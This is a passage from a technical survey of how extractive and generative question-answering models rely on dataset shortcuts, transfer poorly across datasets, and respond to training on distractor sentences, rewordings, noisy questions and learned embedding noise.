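Here $p$ is the model's distribution over positions, $b$ gives each position the share of training answers that fall in its sentence, and $g(x)$ is a learned weight. Because the added term already accounts for position, reflecting it in $p$ improves the training fit less. At test time, the program uses $p$ alone.

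The skew in this experiment is artificial. After fine-tuning on all of SQuAD, BERT scores 88.7 on questions answered in the first sentence and 88.6 on the rest, so position bias probably did not cause the losses on Reddit and Amazon. The experiment still shows that a model will rely on a cue when no training example contradicts it.

### Word overlap, first words and shuffled text

In ordinary question-answering datasets, word overlap with the question is a cue to where the answer is. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) measured how often the answer was in the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question, ignoring common function words. It was there for 76.3% of questions in SQuAD, 46.3% in NewsQA, which uses CNN articles, and 20.5% in a small checked portion of TriviaQA, which pairs trivia questions with Wikipedia pages.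 Passages in NewsQA and TriviaQA have about 30 sentences, compared with five in SQuAD, so overlap is still much better than chance. But a model that learned from SQuAD how much to rely on overlap would make more mistakes on the other two.

BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 on SQuAD questions whose answer was in the sentence most similar to the question, and 66.4 on the others. The gap suggests that BiDAF relied partly on overlap between the question and the sentence, although a model that relied only on overlap would have scored far below 66.4 on the second group.

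In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) tested five BERT models, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, on questions with and without an answer in the passage. When a question overlapped heavily with the passage, more of the models found the answer if there was one, but fewer recognized when there was none. If high-overlap questions were simply easier, the models should have done better on both kinds.

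Models can also use the first word of a question as a cue. One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system, and the passage contains only one date, November 2014. BiDAF answered correctly from the word "when" alone. Given only the first four words of each question, it scored 44.6 F1 on SQuAD, compared with 77.2 for full questions, and 44.4 on NewsQA, compared with 56.4. Sen and Saffari also wrote a simple program that returns the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and so on. It scored 35.9 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, where BERT scored 73.5.

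A shortcut can even make a model appear to understand negation. When Sen and Saffari negated the test questions, changing "who was" to "who wasn't", the model trained on SQuAD 2.0 almost never repeated the original answer, while the other four models usually did. SQuAD 2.0 adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD, and 85% of its training questions containing "n't" had no answer. The model had therefore probably learned to decline to answer when a question contained the contraction.

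Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, altered the test inputs of ten datasets and measured how much of BERT-Large's score survived. On SQuAD, its F1 changed as follows:

| Input | F1 on SQuAD |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.5 |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 |
| Passage without function words | 80.7 |
| Only the sentence most similar to the question | 68.5 |
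| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 |
| Words shuffled across the whole passage | 35.9 |

They shuffled the text in pieces the same length as the answer, so that the answer stayed whole. When they also trained the model on passages with words shuffled within each sentence, it scored 82.4.

Many SQuAD questions can be answered without using grammar or sentence order. A model could still use both when the passage is intact, and rely on matching words only when the passage is scrambled.

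### Transfer between datasets

If models learn cues that are specific to one dataset, they should do worse on others, and they do. Sen and Saffari tested each of their five models on all five datasets:

| Training data | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
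| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

The numbers are F1 scores. On each test set, the model trained on the same dataset did best. QuAC, a set of conversations about Wikipedia articles, is a special case because the researchers removed the earlier turns of each conversation, which left some questions hard to interpret.

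In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) ran a larger comparison with ten datasets, using 75,000 examples from each large one so that size would not affect the result. On average, the best score from training on other data was 31.5% lower, in relative terms, than the score from training on the target dataset. They attribute poor transfer to differences in the language of the passages, the language of the questions and the kind of reasoning required.

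Transfer was best between datasets with similar questions and source text. SearchQA and one version of TriviaQA both combine trivia questions with snippets from web searches. A BERT model trained on that version of TriviaQA scored 39.2 exact match (EM) on SearchQA, compared with 52.2 for a model trained on SearchQA and 8.4 for one trained on SQuAD. WikiHop, like HotpotQA, requires combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, but its questions are database entries instead of sentences. A model trained on HotpotQA scored 10.2 on WikiHop, compared with 52.9 for one trained on WikiHop.

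These comparisons cannot show how much of the accuracy loss comes from shortcuts, because the datasets also differ in many other ways. Miller and colleagues built test sets that avoid most of this problem, and models lost accuracy on those too, but none of these studies traced that loss to a particular cue.

### Unfamiliar words, answer length and the source of questions

Unfamiliar vocabulary may be one cause, though there is little direct evidence for it. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, examined 100 TriviaQA questions that a system declined to answer although its answer would have been right. In 16% of them, they found phrases that would be uncommon in the training data, such as "said bye bye" for "banned". Talmor and Berant offer indirect evidence. They trained both BERT and DocQA, an older network without BERT's pretraining, on SQuAD.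 BERT outscored DocQA by 12.5 points on trivia questions with Wikipedia pages, but by only 5.8 points on those with web snippets. BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, so familiarity with this kind of prose may explain the difference.

A model can often find an answer without knowing what the words mean. Sugawara and colleagues replaced every word in SQuAD with a part-of-speech code and a number, and a BERT model trained on this text still scored 61.2. A model can therefore answer correctly despite an unknown drug name if the words around it match the question. The unknown name is more likely to cause an error when the question uses a different name for the same drug.

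Conventions about answer length can lower a score even when the model has found the right place. The average answer has 3 words in SQuAD and 14 in QuAC. If a model marks three words that all lie inside a 14-word reference answer, its precision is 1 and its recall is 3/14, which gives

$$F1=\frac{2\times 1\times 3/14}{1+3/14}\approx 0.35$$

A SQuAD model that always finds the right place could thus score about 35 on such answers. In NewsQA, annotators marked "93" as the name of a flight, though "Flight 93" would have been just as good. Kamath and colleagues checked 100 TriviaQA answers that their system had given confidently and the scoring program had marked wrong. Of these, 62% were valid alternatives or differed from the reference only in where they began or ended.

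The way researchers collect questions affects their wording and difficulty. SQuAD workers wrote their questions while looking at the paragraph, which encouraged them to repeat its words. NewsQA's question writers saw only a headline and a summary, and trivia enthusiasts wrote TriviaQA's questions before anyone had chosen the documents. A TriviaQA passage may therefore lack the evidence for the answer, or require the reader to link a pronoun to a name many sentences earlier. A model trained on SQuAD gets little practice with such passages.

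### Memorized facts in generative models

A generative model can answer from facts stored in its parameters instead of from the passage. During training, the two sources usually agree, so memory is another rule that can fit the training data. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, separated them by replacing the answer in the passage with another entity of the same type. For example, the passage might say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the change, and calculated a memorization ratio:

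$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out all other answers.

For T5, a generative model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions, 1.5% on development questions whose answers never appeared in training, and 9.3% on NewsQA. The model thus answered from memory instead of the passage mostly on familiar questions. Larger models relied more on memory, with the ratio on training questions rising from below 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Training with poorly matched passages also raised the ratio, presumably because the model learned that the passage often did not help.

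Extractive models almost never gave the memorized answer, since it was no longer in the passage. But at least 15% of the time they chose something other than the substitute answer, so the substitution still disrupted them.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. As in earlier work, larger models gave the memorized answer more often, partly because small models had not memorized some of the facts. Fine-tuning after pretraining made one family of models rely more on memory and another rely more on the text. Rephrasing the question changed the rate of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points, so a rate measured with one prompt describes a model poorly. When a full passage supported the false statement, every model became more likely to answer in line with it.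 Question-answering systems normally supply such a passage, so tests with short statements may overstate how often these systems answer from memory instead of the text.

Memory can also affect answers indirectly. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 Wikipedia excerpts with invented people, places and dates, keeping the structure of each text and its questions. All nine models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did significantly worse on reasoning questions about the invented versions, with drops of up to 15.7% on one type of question. Yet when the models failed, they rarely gave the answer from the real article. Familiar names seem to help a model work through a passage even when it does not recall the answer.

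### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A system could avoid many errors by declining to answer when its confidence is low. For an extractive model, the simplest measure of confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen span. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD and tested it on SQuAD and five other datasets. Among answers with a confidence of 0.6, about 80% were right on SQuAD but only 45% on the other datasets. Average confidence fell on the other datasets, but by less than accuracy.

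They measured this overconfidence but did not test its cause, though the worked example suggests one. A model that relies on the overlap cue learns to be 90% confident because the cue is right 90% of the time in the source domain. The cue looks the same in the target domain, so the model is still 90% confident there but is right only 60% of the time. The softmax function worsens this because it depends only on the differences between scores. With two candidate spans, scores of 5 and 2 give the first span a probability of 95%, and so do scores of −5 and −8. A model can therefore be confident in a span with a low score if the other spans score even lower.

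The harm is greatest when familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed. On an even mix, a system could answer 48.2% of questions at 80% accuracy by declining those it was least confident about. Kamath and colleagues then trained a second, small model that used BERT's probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer to predict whether BERT would be right. Its training data included examples from a third dataset not used in the test. Using this model to decide which questions to decline raised the share answered to 56.1%, while perfect knowledge of BERT's errors would have allowed 74.9%.

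### Which causes perturbed inputs could remove

A perturbation that preserves the answer can weaken a shortcut if it changes the cue and leaves the evidence in place. In the worked example, suppose the developer adds one altered copy of each training passage, in which overlap points to the right sentence only half the time. Across the combined data, overlap is right 70% of the time and reading is right 88% of the time. The best combination of the two then follows reading when they disagree, so accuracy in the target domain rises from 60% to 88%. This assumes that the model cannot recognize the altered copies. If it can, it may keep using overlap wherever the text looks normal.

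The perturbation also has to disrupt the cue that the model relies on. In an experiment by Ko and colleagues, shuffling sentences nearly removed the position bias, but shuffling would not change each sentence's overlap with the question. When they kept the words in order and randomly altered the position numbers that BERT receives, F1 rose only from 37.5 to 50.5.

Perturbations can help less with vocabulary. Replacing words or adding noise to their embeddings may make a model depend less on any single word, but it cannot teach the meaning of a term that the training data never explain. Rewording SQuAD's questions can bring them closer to the way other people write, but it cannot add the questions those people would have asked, or reasoning that the original passages do not require.

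Differences in answer length between datasets are a form of concept shift, so training on perturbed examples that keep their original labels cannot correct for them. Such training may reduce overconfidence on inputs similar to the perturbed ones, because confident errors on those examples produce a high loss, but it is not guaranteed to do so on other unfamiliar text.

To reduce a model's reliance on memorized facts, an edit must change the answer. If the answer stays the same, memory and passage still agree, and training cannot favour one over the other. Longpre and colleagues trained on both the original passages and versions with substituted answers. The memorization ratio on NewsQA fell from 9.3% to 0.6%, and EM on unaltered NewsQA questions rose from 21.4 to 25.8. Part of the EM gain may have come from the fact that every added passage contained its answer, while many of the original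 retrieved passages did not.

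## Training on edited text: distractor sentences, rewording and typing errors

Word overlap with the question is a reliable cue to the answer in SQuAD, partly because ordinary passages rarely contain sentences that share words with the question but don't answer it. Developers can add such distractor sentences to the training passages. Other edits reword the question or passage, delete or replace single words, or imitate typing errors. Edited text is easier to check than noise added to word embeddings, because a person can read an altered example and see whether the answer is still correct.

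A model trained on edited text may do better on new examples of the same edit, on other kinds of edits, or on human-written text from other sources. A gain on one of these does not guarantee a gain on the others.

### Adding a misleading sentence

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced the AddSent test that Miller and colleagues later used. Jia and Liang reasoned that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so a program can't safely reword a passage. AddSent therefore keeps the original text and adds a sentence that resembles the question but is about something else. Their example starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

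1. The program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites from WordNet, a lexical database, and replaces names and numbers with words that have similar embeddings. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one fake answer for each by hand. For this kind of proper noun, it is "Central Park".
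3. About 50 handwritten grammar rules combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar. Three others discard versions that are still ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer.
5. The program tries each remaining version at the end of the passage and keeps the one on which the model does worst.

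Jia and Liang put the distractor sentence at the end of the passage because readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic, and a sentence in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. AddOneSent, the milder version, picks one of the approved sentences at random, so it needs no access to the model.

On 1,000 SQuAD development questions, the average F1 of sixteen published models, all predating BERT, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent and to 46.6 under AddOneSent. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent and to 89.2 under AddOneSent. Much of the human drop under AddSent occurs because it counts the worst of several attempts, and people make occasional mistakes on any passage.

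The models' errors are consistent with using word overlap as a shortcut. In four models that Jia and Liang examined closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence. The strongest of the four was an ensemble of BiDAF networks. Among the questions it still answered correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. An exact match with the original passage apparently made the model less likely to take its answer from the distractor.

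Jia and Liang then retrained BiDAF on the original training data plus altered copies. Correcting a sentence for every training question would have cost too much, so they used the uncorrected statements from the third step. F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while F1 on unaltered questions fell from 75.8 to 75.1.

The improvement barely extended to a slightly different test. In AddSentMod, the misleading sentence comes at the start of the passage and uses other fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. Retrained BiDAF scored 39.2 on it, compared with 34.3 for the original model. It had probably learned two new shortcuts, ignoring the last sentence and rejecting the usual fake answers.

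### Varying the distractors

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to remove both new shortcuts with a method called AddSentDiverse. It inserts the misleading sentence at a random position and picks the fake answer at random from the SQuAD training answers of the same type.

Suppose passages have five sentences and the answer is equally likely to be in any of them. If the program always appends a distractor, the sixth sentence never contains the answer, and a model can safely ignore it. If the program inserts the distractor at a random position, each of the six positions is equally likely to contain the answer, so a model can't use position to rule out a sentence. The fake answers also vary. A city that is wrong in one passage may be the right answer to another question, so a model gains little by learning to reject its name.

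Wang and Bansal used an extended version of BiDAF with pretrained word vectors that depend on context. Altered examples made up 20% of its training data. The columns give F1 on unaltered questions and on four attacks:

| Training data | Unaltered SQuAD | AddSent (at the end) | At the start | At a random position | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
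| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Compared with AddSent training, AddSentDiverse training lowered the score on the original attack by 2.6 points and raised scores on the other three by 17 to 30 points. It lowered the score on unaltered SQuAD by 1.2 points.

The position of the distractors mattered more than the choice of fake answers. A model trained with distractors at the start scored 79.8 when test distractors were also at the start, but 60.2 when they were at the end. When the test used different fake answers, a model trained on a fixed set lost 3.7 points, while one trained on randomly drawn fake answers lost 0.4.

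Wang and Bansal also marked each word in the question or passage that had a synonym or an opposite in the other, so that the model could detect that "domestic" in the question was the opposite of "foreign" in the distractor. With AddSentDiverse training, the marks raised F1 to 78.9 on AddSent and to 84.5 on unaltered questions, where they nearly reversed the loss caused by that training. Without altered training examples, the marks raised the AddSent score by only 2.2 points. Ordinary SQuAD questions seldom require a model to distinguish opposites, so training on them alone did little to teach the model to use the marks.

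All four attacks add a single sentence made by much the same rules, so success on them shows robustness only to edits similar to the one used in training. Wang and Bansal did not test their models on text from other domains.

### Other edits and new domains

Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, provide both missing comparisons. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SQuAD 2.0 and on the same data with AddSentDiverse copies, then tested both models on edits that neither had trained on:

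| Edit at test time | F1, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | F1, with AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|
| Two distractor sentences | 45.3 | 76.5 |
| Synonyms in the sentence containing the answer | 72.0 | 77.3 |
| Question reworded | 43.7 | 45.2 |
| Distractor added and answer removed | 77.8 | 70.9 |

The benefit was large for two distractors, a change much like adding one, and almost disappeared for reworded questions. However, the rewording program produced some bad questions. It turned "In what country is Normandy located?" into "Where does Normany exist?", misspelling the name and dropping the request for a country. Low scores on such questions are partly due to the bad rewording.

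To measure the effect on natural new text, Maharana and Bansal trained RoBERTa on a mixture of six kinds of edit in equal shares and tested it on NewsQA and TriviaQA. They also used a search program to find better mixtures. It tried about 100 sets of proportions, fine-tuned a model with each, and kept the set that scored highest on development questions from the chosen test domain. The table shows F1 on the final test sets, with a separate search for each column:

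| Training | SQuAD 2.0 | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 80.6 | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| Equal mixture | 78.4 | 46.3 | 37.8 |
| Mixture found by search | 80.9 | 49.0 | 41.0 |

The equal mixture gained less than two points on the new domains and lost more than that on SQuAD. The gain is uncertain, because on the development sets it shrank to 0.4 points on TriviaQA and became a loss of 0.1 points on NewsQA.

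The mixtures found by search did better, with gains of 4.0 and 5.0 points. But the search used labelled questions from the target domain, so the experiment isn't strict domain generalization. The researchers also used these questions to decide which stage of training to keep for the model trained without edits, though that is a much narrower choice than picking among 100 mixtures.

The best mixtures differed by target. The one for TriviaQA reworded questions with a probability of 0.83, while the one for NewsQA did not reword them at all. This fits Gao and colleagues' argument that a perturbation should resemble the difference between source and target. Since the mixtures could also include passages with the answer removed, misleading sentences may not account for all the gains.

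### Deleting, replacing and refilling words

Simpler programs edit words at random. One common method, Easy Data Augmentation, replaces some words with synonyms and inserts, swaps or deletes others. It suits tasks such as judging whether a film review is favourable, where the label depends on the whole text and is usually still correct after a word is removed.

In question answering, the correct answer can depend on a single word. Jia and Liang illustrate this with the sentence "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880". If the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880, the stored answer is "Chicago". After "1880" is changed to "1881", the sentence is still fluent and still contains "Chicago", but the passage no longer supports that answer. Training on the altered example with the old answer therefore teaches the model to ignore the date.

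Such damage is likely even at moderate rates of editing. If a program changes each word with a probability of 15%, a three-word answer survives intact with a probability of

$$0.85^3\approx 0.61$$

The program can leave the answer unchanged because the dataset records where it is. The dataset doesn't record which other words make the answer correct, which here include "Tesla", "moved" and "1880". If each word independently has a 15% chance of being changed, at least one important word will change in $1-0.85^3\approx 39\%$ of examples when three words matter, and in $1-0.85^5\approx 56\%$ when five do. The share with wrong answers will be smaller, because some changes are harmless synonyms.

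Edits to the passage can also misplace the answer span. *QA Domain Adaptation using Hidden Space Augmentation and Self-Supervised Contrastive Adaptation* (2022) gives this risk as one reason to alter word embeddings only in the question.

Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, tried to make random edits more natural. Their program corrupts part of a text as BERT's pretraining does, mostly by masking words. A pretrained model then fills the gaps by sampling from its predictions, which produces plausible text close to the original. The program makes five new versions of each training example.

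Plausible text can state different facts. If the program masks the year in the sentence about Tesla, "1881" fits the gap as well as "1880" does. Ng and colleagues therefore allow a new version either to keep the old label or to get a new one from a model trained on the original data. Relabelling would catch some changed answers in question answering, but it would also pass on the first model's mistakes, including those caused by shortcuts.

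Ng and colleagues tested SSMBA on natural new domains, but not on question answering. The table gives average accuracy on domains not used in training. The sentiment results come from a recurrent network, which reads text word by word, and the inference results come from RoBERTa on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
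| No edits | 66.2 | 80.6 |
| Easy Data Augmentation | 63.6 | 80.3 |
| Back-translation | 66.5 | 81.0 |
| SSMBA | 67.3 | 82.4 |

Random word edits made the models worse on new domains. SSMBA improved results on them by one or two points, but it also improved accuracy on the training domains, so some of its benefit may come from learning the task better in general. SSMBA did not change out-of-domain accuracy on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to make existing models fail. Ng and colleagues did not report scores on edited test inputs. Lee and colleagues later compared learned noise with SSMBA in question answering.

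### Rewording by translation

Back-translation translates a text into another language and then back, which usually changes some words and grammar but keeps the meaning. It had already raised the SQuAD scores of QANet, a 2018 reading model. *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether it also helps with unseen domains, as part of an entry to a contest on that problem.

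They translated questions and passages through German, one sentence at a time. Their program then looked for the original answer in the new passage. When the exact words were gone, it compared the pairs of neighbouring letters in each new word with those in the first and last words of the old answer. The similarity of two words with sets of letter pairs $A$ and $B$ is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

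"Color" and "colour", for instance, share three of their six distinct letter pairs, so their similarity is 0.5. The program took the best-matching span as the new answer and dropped the question if no match was good enough. This method can find an answer whose spelling has changed slightly but can fail when the translation replaces the answer with a synonym.

Longpre and colleagues trained the large version of XLNet on six question-answering datasets and tested it on six others. They reworded training questions and passages by back-translation, which means translating text into another language and back. They tried twelve settings, which varied how often they reworded the text and how strongly they favoured examples that were hard for the model. Average F1 on the unseen datasets was 68.1 without back-translation and lower in every setting with it, from 65.6 to 67.5. On the training datasets,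 average F1 was 82.1 without back-translation and ranged from 80.5 to 82.6 with it.

The researchers suggest two explanations. A large pretrained model may already handle most of the variation that back-translation introduces, and six datasets already supply varied text. They saw small gains with a smaller BERT model, which fits the first explanation. Misplaced answers could also have contributed, but the experiment did not measure their effect.

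A much simpler change to the training data worked better. Developers split long passages into segments that fit into a model and commonly discard the segments without the answer. Longpre and colleagues kept these segments and trained the model to select "no answer" for them. For the base version of XLNet, F1 on the unseen datasets rose from 59.6 to 61.2. The model has to read such segments at test time, so keeping them reduced a known difference between training and use.

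### Typing, speech and translation errors

Developers can imitate a shift more closely when they know its source. A question may reach a program through a keyboard, a speech recognizer or a translator, and each introduces its own errors. In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of these errors using 1,190 questions from SQuAD's development data.

For the test, three people retyped the questions without being able to see what they typed. Three people also read the questions aloud to Google's speech recognizer, which transcribed "Lama" as "llama" in one question. The researchers also used Google's translation system to turn professional translations of the questions in ten languages back into English.

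The training errors were synthetic because it was impractical to have people retype or record 90,000 questions. One program introduced typing errors into the questions, another had a synthetic voice read them to a speech recognizer, and a third translated them into German and back. The programs altered only the questions, so the answers kept their positions in the passages.

The table gives BERT's F1 on the human-made tests, with German as the translation language. Every model in the table was also trained on clean SQuAD questions.

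| Errors added in training | Clean questions | Speech | Translation | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 67.1 | 80.0 | 81.8 |
| Typing | 83.9 | 66.0 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Speech | 83.4 | 75.9 | 80.3 | 82.4 |
| Translation | 83.2 | 68.1 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| All three | 80.6 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 78.6 |

Training on synthetic speech errors recovered half of the drop in score on real speech. Training on all three kinds of error raised the speech score by slightly less, 7.5 points, and lowered the score on typed questions by 3.3 points and on clean questions by 4.0. The other gains were at most one point, and training on typing errors alone lowered the speech score. Training on several kinds of error can therefore work less well than training only on the kind that matches the test questions.

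Much of the gain on speech may come from learning to handle missing punctuation, which speech recognizers usually leave out. Adding a question mark to the recognized questions raised the original BERT model's F1 by 6.5 points without retraining, compared with the 8.8 points gained from training on speech errors. The trained model also did better than the original on clean questions with the punctuation removed, scoring 82.7 compared with 79.2.

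Some errors cannot be fixed by any training method. Ravichander and colleagues examined 50 questions that BERT answered correctly when they were written but not after speech recognition, and found that 28% had become meaningless. Translation can also change a question's meaning while leaving it clear. "What earlier market did the Grainger Market replace?" came back from Hindi as "Which earlier market replaced Granger's market?" This reverses the relation between the two markets, so the stored answer no longer fits. Training on many examples like this would teach a model to ignore which market replaced the other.

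These tests fall between synthetic and natural shift, because real people and working software produced the errors but the questions and passages are still SQuAD's. The results support training on errors like those that occur in real use, but they don't show whether the same training helps with a new subject or style of passage.

### Consistent answers to reworded questions

Some tests use neutral rewordings of questions, and others use rewordings meant to mislead the model. *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets* (2020) uses one test of each kind, both based on SQuAD. The neutral test has 1,062 questions that a trained model reworded slightly, and the misleading test has 56 questions that people reworded using words found near a confusing wrong answer.

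Large language models still give different answers when the same question is worded differently. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword factual questions so that they cause errors but keep their meaning. They then tested various models on questions that the models had first answered correctly without a passage. On SimpleQuestions, a dataset that asks for single facts, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 9.9% of these questions wrong after one rewording, and 26.0% wrong in at least one of five rewordings. The figures for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 were 40.1% and 86.7%. Some of the first answers may have been lucky guesses, so a model did not necessarily know every fact it later got wrong.

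Several researchers have fine-tuned language models to answer more consistently. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) did this with multiple-choice questions that had no passage. Two commercial models each reworded every question, and fine-tuning trained the model to restate the question and check that its choice also fitted the new wording. To measure consistency, Choi calculated a model's accuracy on each of three wordings, over several orderings of the choices, and then took the standard deviation of the three accuracies. The published score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average deviation. The table shows this score converted back to percentage points, so lower values mean more consistent answers.

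| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Deviation before | Deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1 | 79.8 | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8 | 68.5 | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7 | 73.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4 | 40.5 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2 | 82.1 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
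| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2 | 95.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases, but Llama's accuracy in mathematics fell by 5.3 points. A model that answers every wording of a question incorrectly is perfectly consistent, so the deviation is of little use without the accuracy.

The gains are hard to attribute to training for two reasons. At test time, only the fine-tuned models received an instruction to restate the question. Choi also built the benchmark from questions on which Llama 3.1 8B was inconsistent, which gave that model an unusually low starting point and more room to improve. All the test questions came from the same benchmark as the training questions, so the experiment did not test whether the gains extend to new domains.

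*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. The system searches for its own passages, so a new wording can change the documents as well as the question. For each of $n$ wordings, the model writes $g$ answers. The reward for answer $o_{ij}$, the $j$-th answer to wording $i$, is its average similarity to the answers for the other wordings:

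$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u\neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g}\text{sim}(o_{ij},o_{um})$$

Suppose three wordings of a question produce the answers "Paris", "Paris" and "Lyon". If identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. "Paris" gets the higher reward even if "Lyon" is correct. When reference answers exist, the method therefore adds a second reward for F1 against them. Across six question-answering datasets, the method made answers more consistent and preserved or improved accuracy.

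Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, train a model to handle rewording without writing new wordings. Their method alters the numbers inside the network as much as possible without raising the loss by more than a set amount, then trains the model under that alteration. They tested it on 100 general requests, each with ten real rewordings. On each request's worst wording, the model won 0.5 to 4 percentage points more of its comparisons against GPT-4's responses than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Training on numerical changes thus helped with real rewordings, though the requests were not a question-answering test.

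The clearest evidence on transfer to another question-answering dataset comes from Yu and colleagues. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on reworded SimpleQuestions and tested it there and on PopQA, another set of factual questions. Each question appeared in up to eight wordings, written either by their trained rewording model or by DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model. The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen3 answered correctly in every wording and in at least one:

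| Test questions | Source of rewordings | Every wording, before | Every wording, after | At least one, before | At least one, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Trained rewording model | 6.1 | 16.9 | 38.3 | 35.4 |
| SimpleQuestions | DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7 | 18.3 | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| PopQA | Trained rewording model | 3.8 | 8.1 | 24.3 | 23.0 |
| PopQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.1 | 10.6 | 26.5 | 24.5 |

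The gain in consistency carried over fully to rewordings from a different source, but it was less than half as large on PopQA. Average accuracy on individual rewordings also rose, by about 5 points on SimpleQuestions and 2 to 3 on PopQA. But the number of questions the model answered correctly in at least one wording fell, so it had become more consistent without learning more facts.

The baseline is Qwen3 before any fine-tuning, so ordinary training on short factual questions might have produced part of the gain. Both datasets also require the model to recall facts without a passage. The improvement on PopQA is therefore evidence of transfer to new questions of a similar kind, but weaker evidence of how well the model would answer questions about a product review or a medical report.

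## Learned random noise on word embeddings

Adding noise to word embeddings can change the input in smaller steps than editing whole words. BERT represents a word such as "Chicago" as a vector of 768 numbers, and a program can shift all of them slightly while keeping the vector closer to "Chicago" than to any other word. How far the vector can safely move depends on the word and its sentence, so Lee and colleagues trained a small network to choose the noise for each word. They called the method Stochastic Word Embedding Perturbation (SWEP).

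### How SWEP perturbs an input

For each training example, the program takes these steps:

1. It runs the question and passage through the model as in ordinary fine-tuning and computes the loss on the correct answer. It keeps the encoder's output $h_t$ for each token $t$.
2. A two-layer noise network reads $h_t$ and predicts a mean $\mu_t$ and a variance $\sigma_t^2$. Each is a vector with one entry for every number in the word embedding.
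3. The program draws a vector $\epsilon_t$ of standard normal random numbers and computes the noise $z_t=\mu_t+\sigma_t\odot\epsilon_t$, where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.
4. It multiplies the token's word embedding $e_t$ by the noise, giving $\tilde e_t=e_t\odot z_t$.
5. It runs the perturbed embeddings through the same model and computes the loss on the same answer.
6. It updates the question-answering model and the noise network together.

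Suppose one entry of an embedding is 0.50, and the noise network predicts a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the random draw is −0.5, the noise is 1.1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.95, and the entry becomes 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475. The program makes a new draw each time it reaches this example. Because the noise multiplies the embedding, large entries change more than small ones for the same noise, and an entry of zero stays at zero.

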